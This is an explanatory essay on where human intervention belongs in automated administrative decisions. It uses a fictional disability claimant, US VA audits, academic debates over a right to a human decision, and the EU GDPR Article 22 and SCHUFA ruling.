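# Fully automated and human-supervised administrative decisions: where human intervention should sit

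## The steps of an administrative decision and where a person can stand in them

An administrative decision applies general rules to one person's case, for example to determine whether a widow receives a pension or how much a disabled worker gets each month. Public bodies have used computers for parts of this work for decades. In an automated decision, software produces the outcome, which takes effect without anyone considering the case. A decision-support tool gives a score, ranking or recommendation to a person who then decides. Many arrangements fall between these two, and they affect many people. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), a statement to Congress by the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) alone paid over $195 billion in disability compensation to more than 6.9 million veterans and family members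 in the 2025 fiscal year.

Lenders, employers and insurers also make decisions that can change someone's life. The fields that matter most here are public benefits, credit, employment and medical treatment. An organisation that introduces software in any of these fields has to decide at which steps people should still act and what they should be able to do there.

### One claim from start to finish

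Maria Keane, a fictional claimant, is 52 and had to stop working in a warehouse because of her back. She applies for a monthly disability benefit, which the agency pays to anyone who scores 15 points or more on a list of physical limits: 6 points for being unable to sit for half an hour, 6 for being unable to lift five kilograms, and 4 for being unable to walk 200 metres. All three apply to Keane, so her correct score is 16.

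The decision on her claim begins before she applies, when somebody writes the rules or builds the model. People at this step choose the 15-point line, turn the statute into conditions that a computer can apply, and test the result on old cases. They don't know about Keane, but their choices affect every claimant. At VA, pension service staff wrote the rules for automating a death benefit for veterans' survivors, and the department's IT office turned them into code. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), an audit by the department's inspector general, shows the risk that a defect in a rule will recur wherever the rule applies. At least 8,000 of roughly 8,100 automated grants in one year had a legal or procedural defect in the decision or the letter, mainly incomplete lists of evidence and missing findings in the claimant's favour, although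 the evidence supported most of the grants.

Next the agency collects data: Keane's form, her earnings record and letters from her doctors. A person can interview her, order an examination or notice that a page is missing. Software can do much of the fetching. *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims* (Robles, 2026) quotes an official as saying that the US Social Security Administration can now obtain a claimant's complete medical records within seconds or minutes. That saves a lot of time, because deciding is one of the quickest parts of a claim. Paul Shute, a former VA official, told Leah Rosenbaum of The War Horse in 2026 that about 86% of the time a claim was pending went on gathering evidence, making sense of it and then giving the veteran an answer. If the letter about Keane's walking never reaches her file, her score drops to 12, and the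 agency can refuse her even if every later step works perfectly.

For Keane, computing the result means adding three numbers, which an official can do by hand or repeat to check the machine. Real calculations are harder, and VA's compensation calculator underestimated amounts for certain complex illnesses and injuries when the inspector general examined a set of test scenarios, according to the Dayton Daily News article *VA's disability calculator produced wrong results, costing some vets thousands of dollars*.

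An official may then approve the result, replace it with a different one (an override) or send the file back for more evidence. The official may also simply defer to the software, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. But overriding the software does not guarantee a better decision. FedScoop's *VA OIG* describes a dozen overrides of VA's claims software that lacked proper justification and led to more than $67,000 in wrongful payments and medical costs.

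Nothing changes for Keane until the decision takes effect, when money starts, stops or shrinks. A person or a legal deadline can still delay that effect after the result is reached. VA may not cut disability compensation until it has notified the veteran and allowed 60 days for evidence against the cut, as VA OIG (2026) explains in a separate audit. Claims processors carry out this safeguard, and VA OIG estimated that they made at least one error in about 34% of reduction cases in 2024. The errors ranged from insufficient notice to outdated internal record sheets, so the figure does not measure how many veterans wrongly lost money.

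If the agency refuses Keane, she can ask for a review, and someone who took no part in the refusal can read the file afresh and order payment. A review only helps people who ask for one. The War Horse reports that a senior VA official told Congress the department's appeal rate has held at around 11%. That rate is little evidence of whether the decisions that weren't appealed were right.

Finally, a person can oversee the system as a whole by sampling finished cases, comparing refusal rates between groups of claimants, and ordering a repair or a halt. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar, allows for spreading this work over several people, levels of hierarchy and organisations. Its usefulness still depends on what the overseers check. VA's checklist for automated death-benefit decisions covered whether the software had extracted the data correctly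 and reached the right outcome, but left out much of what the law requires in the letters. A VA analyst had reported in April 2020 that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The pension service took no action, the department closed the report the same month, and the omission was still there in 2023 and 2024. VA OIG closed its recommendation on the checklist in July 2026, but its recommendation to strengthen and monitor the automation remains open.

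### Rules, predictions and drafted text

Keane's points come from a rule-based system. People wrote the conditions in advance, the same facts always give the same score, and anyone who doubts the score can look up the condition behind it.

A predictive model works from past cases instead of conditions someone has written. Trained on the records of 50,000 earlier claimants, it might give a probability of 0.7 that Keane will be back at work within a year. If the model is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 claimants with that score do return to work, but the score doesn't establish whether Keane will be one of them. Someone also has to decide how the agency uses the score, such as whether to deny a long-term award above 0.6 or only above 0.8, and that is a policy choice even if the threshold ends up in a settings file.

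A general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can use a recording of Keane's interview to draft the assessment that describes how far she walks and what she can lift. Because it need not give a score or a verdict, it can pass for a typing aid, but the points follow from the facts in its draft. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied 17 local authorities in England and Scotland through 39 interviews and found social workers using such tools to draft statutory assessments, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. The campaign group CARE (2026), summarising the research, notes that false warnings of suicidal thoughts appeared in official records in some cases. The institute's Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice*, also sees a real benefit, which is that social workers have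 considerably more time to spend with people, provided that somebody reviews the drafts properly.

A shift of emphasis in a summary is harder to catch than an invented suicide warning. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics swapped the gender in the care records of 617 older people and used language models to summarise both versions. In one pair, the summary for an 84-year-old man mentioned a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility", while the summary of the same notes for a woman described her as "independent", according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*. Google's Gemma showed the strongest bias, while Meta's Llama 3 used gender-neutral language. Both models date from 2024, so the result provides little evidence about current ones, but it shows how a summary can affect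 a case. If a draft changes Keane's "cannot walk 200 metres" to "walks independently", she loses 4 points and is refused even though the rules are applied correctly.

Thomas told Congress that VA expects generative AI to take on document intake, classification and even "preliminary adjudication", and warned that the opacity of such systems could make errors hard to detect. An auditor can check a points table by redoing the sum, but has to go back to the recording to check a drafted assessment.

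### Four functions, each automated to its own degree

Software can be involved in a claim at so many points that "is this decision automated?" rarely has a yes-or-no answer. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Designers can set each function anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, so a single system can combine four different levels. For Keane's claim, the range looks like this:

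| Function | Mostly manual | Shared | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | An official writes to her doctors | Software requests the records and an official chases the gaps | Software fetches and files everything |
| Analysing it | An official reads the whole file | Software marks the passages on sitting, lifting and walking | Software converts the records into points |
| Choosing | Osei decides from the file | Software proposes a refusal and Osei decides | Software selects award or refusal |
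| Acting | A clerk enters the payment and writes the letter | Software prepares both and a clerk releases them | Software pays and sends the letter |

VA has used or planned several of these combinations. Its Automated Decision Support tool, in use for more than 170 diagnostic codes, collects evidence and compiles a summary sheet, and a claims processor then decides the rating. Smart Ratings Recommendation would have automated more of the choosing function by proposing a rating for a processor to approve, but the department has paused it indefinitely. For the death benefit, all four functions run automatically when a claim meets every rule.

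Keeping a person at the choosing step does not correct mistakes made in the two functions before it. The inspector general found in 2023 that the evidence tool had missed relevant information and failed to recognise duplicates, and that inaccurate decisions followed. Fox News reported that 27% of the 60 high-blood-pressure claims auditors reviewed had ended in a wrong decision. The sample was small and covered only one condition, and VA has since changed the tool to the inspector general's satisfaction. But complaints continue. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) cites employees who blame an automated claims tool for errors, delays and denials.

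### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's position refer to a loop, the sequence from input to decision to effect. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. With a human on the loop, decisions take effect by default while a person watches and can step in. With humans out of the loop, nobody approves or monitors individual decisions. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), an introductory guide, illustrates these positions with a crowded hospital where a model rates a patient as ineligible for emergency care. Under full automation, the rating bars the patient at once. A nurse on the loop, who knows the patient's history, may spot the mistake and override it. A nurse in the loop must approve or replace every rating before it takes effect.

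People use these phrases loosely, partly because the phrases have several origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "in the loop" to aviation, where the user must prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where someone authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's responses help train the model.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a causal test in place of the spatial picture. The test is whether the system would still produce a decision without the person. If it would not, the person's involvement is constitutive. If it would, but the person could have stopped or changed the decision, the involvement is corrective. Suppose Keane's refusal appears on Osei's screen. The agency could design the system to send the letter only when he clicks "approve", or to send it on Friday at five unless he clicks "stop". The two screens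 might look almost identical, but if Osei is ill all week, the approval design leaves Keane waiting, while the veto design sends her a refusal that no one has read. Approval and veto are next to each other, at levels 5 and 6, on the scale that Parasuraman and colleagues used. Baum and Laux argue that the human role changes in kind between them, and this example suggests they are right.

Timing also matters for anyone in a corrective position. Baum and Laux call correction synchronous if it can happen before the individual decision takes effect, even if decisions wait overnight in a batch. Asynchronous correction, such as a weekly audit that leads to new settings, helps later claimants. Anticipatory correction means limits that people set beforehand and can revise, such as a rule that the system may never refuse a claim while a medical letter is outstanding. An appeal fits this scheme awkwardly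 because it changes Keane's own decision, but only after that decision has taken effect. It is easier to treat the appeal as a separate process with its own gate, which requires a tribunal member for any ruling.

Whether a person is in the loop also depends on the process. VA's death-benefit system grants some claims automatically and sends any it cannot grant to a claims processor, so a person is involved in every refusal.

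A gate is not necessarily the better safeguard, because an official who approves 200 files a day without reading them is constitutive by definition but protects no one. Baum and Laux therefore reserve "human oversight" for people prepared and positioned to monitor a system and intervene, which they classify as a corrective role. Someone who both approves cases and oversees the system is partly checking their own work, so Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer at another level. One objection is that a careful caseworker stops a bad refusal as effectively as a supervisor. This seems true if the caseworker's involvement is meaningful, that is, if they have the authority, information and time to reach a different result. The causal test does not measure authority, information or time.

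### What makes a decision high-stakes

An error in a library fine calls for a different arrangement from an error that affects Keane's income. Parasuraman and colleagues list the severity of a decision's consequences among their criteria for how far to automate. For decisions about people, that severity depends first on the size of the loss, which varies with the person as well as the sum. The same benefit may be nearly all of Keane's income and a modest supplement for a claimant with savings.

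It also depends on whether anyone can reverse the harm. Back payment restores the money but not the flat that Keane gave up when she could not pay the rent. A lender that reconsiders a mortgage application may be too late if the house has gone to another buyer, as may an employer that admits a mistake after filling the job. How quickly the harm occurs also matters. A patient turned away by a hospital may come to harm within hours, before any review could start, whereas 60 days' notice of a benefit cut leaves time to act.

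The last consideration is whether the person can contest the decision. To do so, they must know that a decision was made, learn the reasons, and reach somebody with the power to change it. A job applicant may never find out that software ranked the applications. Appeals, where they exist, can also be slow. John Cordle, a Navy veteran whom The War Horse interviewed, filed a claim in 2022, received three denials, and won before the Board of Veterans' Appeals only in late 2025, gaining $1,400 a month. Poor decision letters make contesting harder still. VA OIG estimated that the notices for at least 7,000 automated death-benefit decisions left out findings in the survivor's favour. Those findings bind later decision-makers, and a survivor might need them in a future dispute. These survivors had won their claims. The same omission does more harm in an adverse decision, one that refuses, reduces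 or withdraws something or imposes a debt, because the person has to argue against what the letter says.

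## Reasons for keeping a person and reasons for removing one

Suppose that Osei, the official handling Keane's claim, and a computer program would refuse exactly the same claimants. Some legal scholars think Keane would still lose something if the program decided alone, and others think she would gain. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examined the possible grounds for such a right and found that none justifies it in general. People design every program and choose its data, so every automated decision would already satisfy a right to "some human involvement". Huq thinks the right is meaningful only if it requires a person to exercise judgment after the software has classified the individual.

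Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine jobs that a person in the loop might do, from correcting errors to absorbing blame, and criticize policymakers for rarely specifying which one they want. They take no side on whether people or machines should decide, but they warn of a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker falls into the trap by adding a person because people handle odd cases better than software does, and assuming that the strengths of both will combine. The result may instead be a slow process in which the person has no real chance to exercise judgment.

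### Facts the system has no field for

Software can use only the facts it receives. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil tells of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose application for federal housing assistance failed because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only when "one conscientious human being" looked into the result. Huq's argument from this story assumes that the claimant has information the system lacks, that a person will obtain it from her, and that the person will then judge it well.

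Huq doubts that reviewers will judge well. Claimants with money or education are more likely to appeal, whether or not the machine wronged them, and a reviewer has no easy way to tell honest claimants from dishonest ones. In a hypothetical program that refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, 200 claimants appeal, of whom 50 deserved the benefit. If reviewers approve 40 of those 50 and mistakenly approve 15 of the other 150, wrong outcomes fall from 100 to 75, but if they mistakenly approve 45, wrong outcomes rise to 105. Huq expects human review to raise the error rate more often than not, and cites studies in which probation officers' overrides made risk predictions less accurate.

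This way of counting gives wrong awards and wrong refusals equal weight. Huq defends this by arguing that an undeserving claimant takes a benefit that could have gone to someone in need. That is true of a fixed stock of housing places. But Keane's benefit goes to everyone who scores 15 points, so a wrong award costs public money but takes nothing from another claimant.

Huq also points out that many laws settle in advance which facts count. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour leaves no room for a driver's explanation, whereas an instruction to "drive reasonably" does. But this doesn't help with Taylor's background check or Keane's missing letter, where the law already counts the fact and the system has it wrong. On Taylor's case, Huq replies that a single error does not establish a wrong, since criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt and so accept that some convictions will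 be mistaken. But criminal courts also hear appeals, and accepting that errors will happen is different from leaving a known error in place.

Better software weakens the argument from missing facts. A fixed form has no box for "my doctor's letter went to the old address", but a language model can read that sentence and ask a follow-up question. Keane would still need a way to correct her file and someone to turn to if the software rejected the correction.

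### Rules that do not fit the case

A system can have all the facts right and still produce a result that makes no sense for the person. A claimant might be able to walk 200 metres, but only once a day, and then have to lie down until evening. He would get no points for walking under the list that gives Keane 4. Crootof and colleagues use the term "situational correction" for a person adjusting such a result. Their example is software that estimates the risk of an operation on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can adjust the estimate.

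In *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025) defend individual assessment on administrative law grounds. The principle of proportionality requires a measure to be appropriate, necessary and not excessively burdensome. They argue that in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, minor discrepancies led to severe sanctions, including the withdrawal of benefits, because nobody adequately assessed the individual case. In a hypothetical similar to Keane's, they argue that a system that rejects disability claims on rigid thresholds, without letting applicants supply medical or social context, would restrict the right to be heard.

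The argument conflates a point about prediction with one about authority. Training data contains more common cases than rare ones, so models tend to do worse on the rare ones, and better models can narrow that gap. Authority is a separate problem, because to pay the man who walks once a day, somebody has to decide that the purpose of the benefit outweighs the wording of the list, and past cases don't contain a correct answer to check that decision against. Huq himself thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component. He wrote before language models could produce fluent arguments about ethics. But Cary Coglianese's *A Right to a Better Decision*, which defended Huq in The Regulatory Review after ChatGPT's release, still makes an exception for fundamental value choices.

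This argument supports keeping a person only where the law gives that person discretion. If the statute makes 15 points the sole test, Osei has to refuse the man however carefully he reads the file. Crootof and colleagues also caution that if officials tailor decisions by default, claimants lose the fairness of having like cases treated alike. This suggests giving officials a power to override, with stated grounds, for the few cases that need it.

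### Giving reasons

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer describes giving reasons as "a way of showing respect for the subject" and of opening a conversation. Keane also needs reasons to decide whether to accept a refusal or fight it. Neither point is an argument for a human decision unless only a person who reasoned their way to the result can give those reasons.

Huq rejects that step, arguing that governments often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. Huq also argues that the reasons for a machine's decision do exist, in its designers' earlier choices of data and goals. This answer is only partly convincing, because the designers' reasons explain why the agency asks about walking at all but not why Keane lost.

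A rule-based system can explain why she fell short, perhaps better than a hurried official could: she scored 12, she needed 15, and the file held no evidence about walking. For such systems, the argument supports a well-written letter, but a person need not write it. A predictive model is harder to explain, because a score of 0.7 may depend on more variables than anyone can follow. Putting Osei's name under the score doesn't make it easier to explain. Unless he forms his own view from the file, his explanation is what Crootof and colleagues call a post hoc rationalisation.

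Language models add a new problem because they can produce plausible reasons for almost any result. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to cut the time for rulings on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. Software would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, and recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would sign and issue the decision, or revise it if they disagreed, in which case the state's employment department would investigate the discrepancy. Five minutes may be enough to read a short ruling but not to work through a long transcript, and only disagreement would lead to an investigation. The claimant would get reasons signed by a person who might have considered little beyond whether the draft looked right.

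### Having someone to answer for the decision

Kastanas and Pavlidis argue that when software and people both contribute to a decision, it becomes hard to say who is accountable for it. Their example is the British school examinations of 2020, when an algorithm downgraded thousands of students' A-level results and it was unclear whether the government, the exam regulator or the developers were responsible. The argument for having a person decide is that someone identifiable could have decided otherwise and can be made to explain the decision. This argument hardly depends on accuracy, because even a system that errs once in 100,000 cases needs someone who must explain and repair that error.

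The organisation may hold the wrong person responsible. The researcher M.C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and those who built it. Crootof and colleagues also describe a broader tendency to blame the human in the loop, citing among their examples the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system let helmsmen transfer steering control without knowing it, and the notice showing which station had control was too small for them to spot the error. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

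It is fair to hold an official who clears 200 files a day responsible for a refusal if he had the power, information and time to decide differently. If the fault lies in a rule, whoever approved the rule should answer for it, and making the official sign the refusal only hides who that is.

Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Assessing Automated Administration* that automation might instead make government more accountable, because a machine-learning system works only if someone states its goal with mathematical precision. This is a good point about legislators, who could see exactly what an agency is pursuing, but it is much less help to Keane, who wants somebody to answer for a lost letter.

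### Treating the person with respect

The legal scholar Lee Bygrave reads Europe's restrictions on automated decisions as a response to the fear that people's "data shadows", the images of them held in records, will displace the people themselves. On this view, letting a machine make an important decision about Keane treats her as an object, even if the decision is right. Crootof and colleagues separate a strong version of this view, in which the decider's humanity itself matters, from a weak one, in which the person shows respect by doing something useful, such as listening or explaining. The weak version depends on the arguments above, so only the strong version adds a new reason for keeping a person.

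Huq replies that dealing with a human decider can be humiliating. A claimant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in minutes and may dislike her, and welfare claimants especially face stigma. Some people would rather tell a machine. Coglianese adds that eBay's automated dispute service works so well that customers who use it are more inclined to return than customers who never had a dispute. But Keane has only one agency to apply to, unlike an unhappy eBay customer, who can shop elsewhere.

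Surveys of what people prefer don't settle whether to keep a person in the decision. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes how people tend to favour human deciders even though algorithms generally do better. An experiment by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, cited by Crootof and colleagues, found that people saw legal decisions as less legitimate as AI's role in them grew, but that the source of the data mattered far more. If legitimacy is the aim, an agency might gain more by not buying data from third parties than by adding an official.

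Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to arguing that machines should decide because humans decide badly. They maintain that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations that this comparison leaves out. Even *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, which expects algorithms to serve democratic accountability well, acknowledges that a government run by them might be less empathic. Huq concedes in a footnote that he may have no complete response to the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, who holds that the law's moral claim on citizens depends on treating them as responsible participants. Anyone who accepts Allan's premise will want a human hearing however accurate the software becomes. The premise does not justify a click by an official whom Keane never meets, because Keane takes no part in that step.

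Respect can also mean being judged on one's own conduct. Suppose the agency accuses Keane of working secretly, either because it holds a payslip in her name or because 90% of claimants with her spending pattern turn out to have jobs. If she is innocent, the payslip needs an explanation, such as forgery or another person named Keane, whereas the statistic doesn't, because 10% of such claimants have no job. Huq, drawing on the philosopher Martin Smith, accepts that this difference matters when the state punishes or blames someone for past acts. It matters much less for predictions. But the objection is to statistical evidence, whether an official or a program relies on it, and a program can also use individual evidence such as a payslip.

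### Like cases and unlike officials

The case for automation starts with the flaws in human judgment, which can be both biased, with errors that lean in one direction, and noisy, with judgments that vary when they should agree. *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), a lecture published on the Blog of the APA, argues that algorithms are likely to improve accuracy in many settings for both reasons. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) call human decision-making an algorithm too, one with a poor memory that gets tired and has prejudices nobody can inspect. They argue that the machine should be compared with the officials an agency really has. They report elsewhere that the outcomes of US disability claims differ markedly from one official to another.

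US federal sentencing guidelines once bound judges to a range of sentences based on the offence and the offender's record. Huq likens this to a very simple algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Crystal Yang's 2014 study, which Huq cites, found that the differences between judges then doubled, and that a defendant who happened to be assigned a harsh judge could receive a sentence six months longer. Some studies also found wider racial disparities.

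Sentencing leaves more to judgment than a points table does, so the size of the effect may not carry over to benefits decisions. A gap between two judges shows that a person's liberty depended on who heard the case, though it doesn't show which judge was right. No one would defend the choice of judge as a reason for a sentence, and this objection would hold even if the judges were correct on average.

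Automation removes that kind of luck. But a program treats cases alike only in the respects it records. It can't distinguish a claimant who really has 12 points from Keane, who has 12 because a page is missing. It also repeats its mistakes consistently. Coglianese and Lai answer that correcting one shared program may be easier than retraining many officials. That is plausible, but somebody still has to make the correction, and VA left a known omission in its automated letters for years.

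An agency can also reduce the role of luck while keeping its human deciders. In *Machines Finding Injustice*, Laqueur and Copus propose training a model on a court's past decisions and using it to flag outliers, the decisions most likely to result from carelessness, bias or an unusual mood, for people to review. In an agency, the software would flag a refusal that is unusual compared with colleagues' decisions, and someone else would reread the file.

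### Speed, cost and the chance to test

Delay harms people with valid claims. *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), a short essay by Coglianese and Lai in The Regulatory Review, gives the example of the US tax authority. In early 2022 the authority estimated that it still had as many as 35 million returns from the previous year to process, and it planned to hire up to 10,000 people. Money spent on checking also can't be spent on anything else. Huq borrows from the judge Henry Friendly the principle that at some point the cost of a further safeguard substantially outweighs its benefit to individuals. He calls a human check that costs money and adds errors "undue process".

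One reason to keep a person is to slow down penalties, although speed is a benefit when the system is paying people. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS that accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes many of them did not check, and began to seize wages and tax refunds if no answer came. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. Human review still left many errors, but people work slowly, and that alone would have limited the number of accusations. Crootof and colleagues list such "friction" among the legitimate reasons for involving a person, and it applies even when the person is inaccurate.

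Another advantage of a program is that an agency can test it on thousands of old cases before using it on a new one. Coglianese and Lai cite research estimating that using algorithms in bail decisions could cut jailing by up to 42% with no rise in crime. Another study estimated that using algorithms to target water pollution inspections could find up to 600% more violators. Both figures are projections, not results from actual use. Coglianese and Lai also say that the agency must be able to state its goal precisely and must have relevant, up-to-date data. Predicting whether Keane will return to work within a year is a precise enough goal, but judging whether she deserves support is not, and no test can measure how often a program gets that judgment right.

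Huq concludes that people should have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one made by a system that avoids flawed training data, meets the industry's usual standards, and respects due process, privacy and equality. For decisions whose accuracy can be tested, this is a better demand than a human signature. But it protects claimants as a group, and a system that fully satisfies it could still wrongly refuse Keane.

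### From arguments to points of intervention

Several of these arguments can be right at once, because they support different arrangements. *The right to human decision*, a paper from 2026, distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out in favour of a human decider, and a ban on machines for certain decisions. The argument from missing facts supports the right to contest. The argument from respect supports the right to opt out, since claimants differ in whether they would rather face a person or a machine. Cohen, Babic and Gerke (2023), in *How AI can Learn from the Law*, would bring in human experts only on appeal, which reconciles the huge number of algorithmic decisions with the public's reluctance to give up human judgment. The quality of the reviewer matters under any of these arrangements. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making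 under the GDPR and AI Act*, notes that reviewers may lack skill or have their own biases, and that the people whose cases they handle have no influence over this.

| Argument | Effect of more accurate software | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts without a field | Weakens it, especially if the software can read and ask about free text | A chance to correct the file, and human review on request | Approval by someone who sees only the same data |
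| Unusual cases | Weakens the point about prediction but not the point about authority | A power to override, where the law gives discretion | A signature on every file |
| Giving reasons | Little, unless the software can also explain itself | Clear letters from rule-based systems; an official's own judgment where a model cannot explain a refusal | A signature under reasons that software drafted |
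| Answerability | None | A named official who authorises the system and can stop it | Blaming a caseworker who had no real choice |
| Respect, in the strong version | None | A hearing, or the option of a human decider | An unseen official's click |
| Friction | Weakens it, since there are fewer wrong penalties to slow down | A person who must issue each penalty or refusal | Human approval of awards |
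| Like cases alike | Strengthens the case for automation | People writing the rules, software applying them, and human review of outliers | Overrides without stated grounds |
| Speed and cost | Strengthens the case for automation | Automatic awards, with staff time kept for refusals, doubtful cases and appeals | Automatic penalties |
| Testing before use | Strengthens the case for automation | Human authorisation and monitoring of the whole system | Abolishing appeals |

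## How the law separates automated decisions from human ones

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, forbids some decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Where an exception lifts the ban, the person affected can still contest the decision and demand that a human review it. If Osei really decides Keane's claim with the software's help, the refusal normally falls outside Article 22, but if he only clicks to confirm the software's result, it may fall inside. Organisations therefore have a legal incentive to put somebody at the choosing step whether or not that person improves anything, and regulators and courts have had to work out when to disregard that person's involvement.

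### The tests in Article 22

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went through the tests in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, a case about a refused loan. Lawyers usually call it the SCHUFA judgment, after the credit agency involved. The judgment is easier to follow after applying the tests to Keane. Suppose that she lives in an EU country and that software refuses her claim at 12 points without anyone reviewing it.

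There has to be a decision, but the GDPR doesn't define the word. Recital 71, part of the explanatory text before the law's articles, gives the examples of an automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Keane's refusal is clearly a decision. The software's earlier failure to collect her doctor's letter is probably not one, even though it settled the outcome. To challenge that mistake, she would have to rely on the GDPR's separate requirement that organisations keep personal data accurate.

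The decision must also be based solely on automated processing. The kind of software doesn't matter. Article 22 expressly includes profiling, which is the automated evaluation of, for example, a person's health, finances or performance at work, but adding up three numbers from a points table also counts as automated processing.

The next test is the decision's effect on the person. A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or obligations, as the refusal of a statutory benefit does. Nobody has a right to a bank loan, so a refused borrower has to show that the decision affects her "similarly significantly", which the CJEU accepted for credit. An automatic award of a benefit also has a legal effect, so an EU agency that copied VA's death-benefit system would need an exception for its awards.

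There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Keane has no contract with the agency. Her consent would mean little, because a claimant who can't pay her rent can't realistically refuse. That leaves authorisation by law, which is what public bodies usually rely on. Her file is also full of health data, and a decision based on such data needs suitable safeguards and either her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

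The required safeguards depend on the exception. Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22 guarantees at least the rights to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. Under the exception for authorisation by law, the authorising statute must provide the safeguards, which Article 22 doesn't list. Drawing on recital 71, the CJEU held that the statute must guarantee the same three rights and require the organisation to use appropriate statistical methods, correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination. The organisation must also tell people that it makes decisions automatically and give them meaningful information about the logic, which matters most when someone contests a decision.

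The CJEU held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not the person invokes it. The article's wording, a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, could also mean that a decision is lawful until somebody objects, but the court rejected that reading. For Keane the difference is large, because a claimant who doesn't know that software refused her can't object.

### The SCHUFA judgment

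SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders information about consumers. One of its products is a score that gives the probability that a person will do something in future, such as repay a loan. SCHUFA calculates the score by placing the person in a group of people with similar characteristics and assuming that she will behave as they did.

A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but would not say which factors it had used or how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

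OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. When the commissioner declined to act, she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU. The CJEU answered more than five years after her complaint.

If the court had accepted SCHUFA's defence that only the bank decides, OQ could not have got the logic behind her score from either firm. The defence has some force, because a score is not itself a refusal and the bank may or may not act on it. But SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, because it would have made no decision. The bank would have had to explain it if its refusal was automatic, but could not have done so because it never had the formula. Two firms could therefore have avoided Article 22 by dividing a job that one could not lawfully do alone. The Wiesbaden court described this gap, and the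 CJEU agreed that a narrow reading would let companies circumvent the article.

The CJEU therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on the score when making, carrying out or ending a contract. It reasoned that "decision" is broad enough to cover the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that the scoring was automated profiling. On the score's effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient.

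The CJEU applied the word "solely" to SCHUFA's calculation, which is automatic by nature, rather than to the bank's handling of the application, and it did not examine what the loan officers did. Oddly, this means that even if an officer had read every file carefully, the score would still have been an automated decision as long as the refusals followed it. The test therefore depends on how much influence the software has, although most discussion of human involvement concerns what the person does.

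The judgment made credit scoring of this kind unlawful unless an exception applies. A section of Germany's data protection act was a possible basis for an exception, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was sufficient because it regulates the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU left that question to the German court and warned that SCHUFA would be breaching the prohibition if the section did not provide an exception.

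The ruling's formal answer also covers only credit agencies, predictions about repayment, and contracts, though its reasoning reaches further. If Keane's agency bought return-to-work scores from a contractor and denied a long-term award to nearly everyone above 0.6, the same gap would exist, because the contractor would have the formula and the agency would have the power to decide. A court would probably extend the reasoning to her case. If the agency built the model itself, it would have both, so the argument from the gap would be much weaker. The dispute would then be about whether Osei had a real part in the decision.

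### A bank that refuses 98% and a bank that refuses 60%

If a bank buys credit scores from an agency and refuses 980 of the 1,000 applicants who score below its cut-off, that is "almost all cases" on any reading. The agency's score therefore counts as an automated decision, even if a loan officer signs all 980 letters. The 20 exceptions show that officers can depart from the score, but an ordinary applicant with a low score can still expect to be refused.

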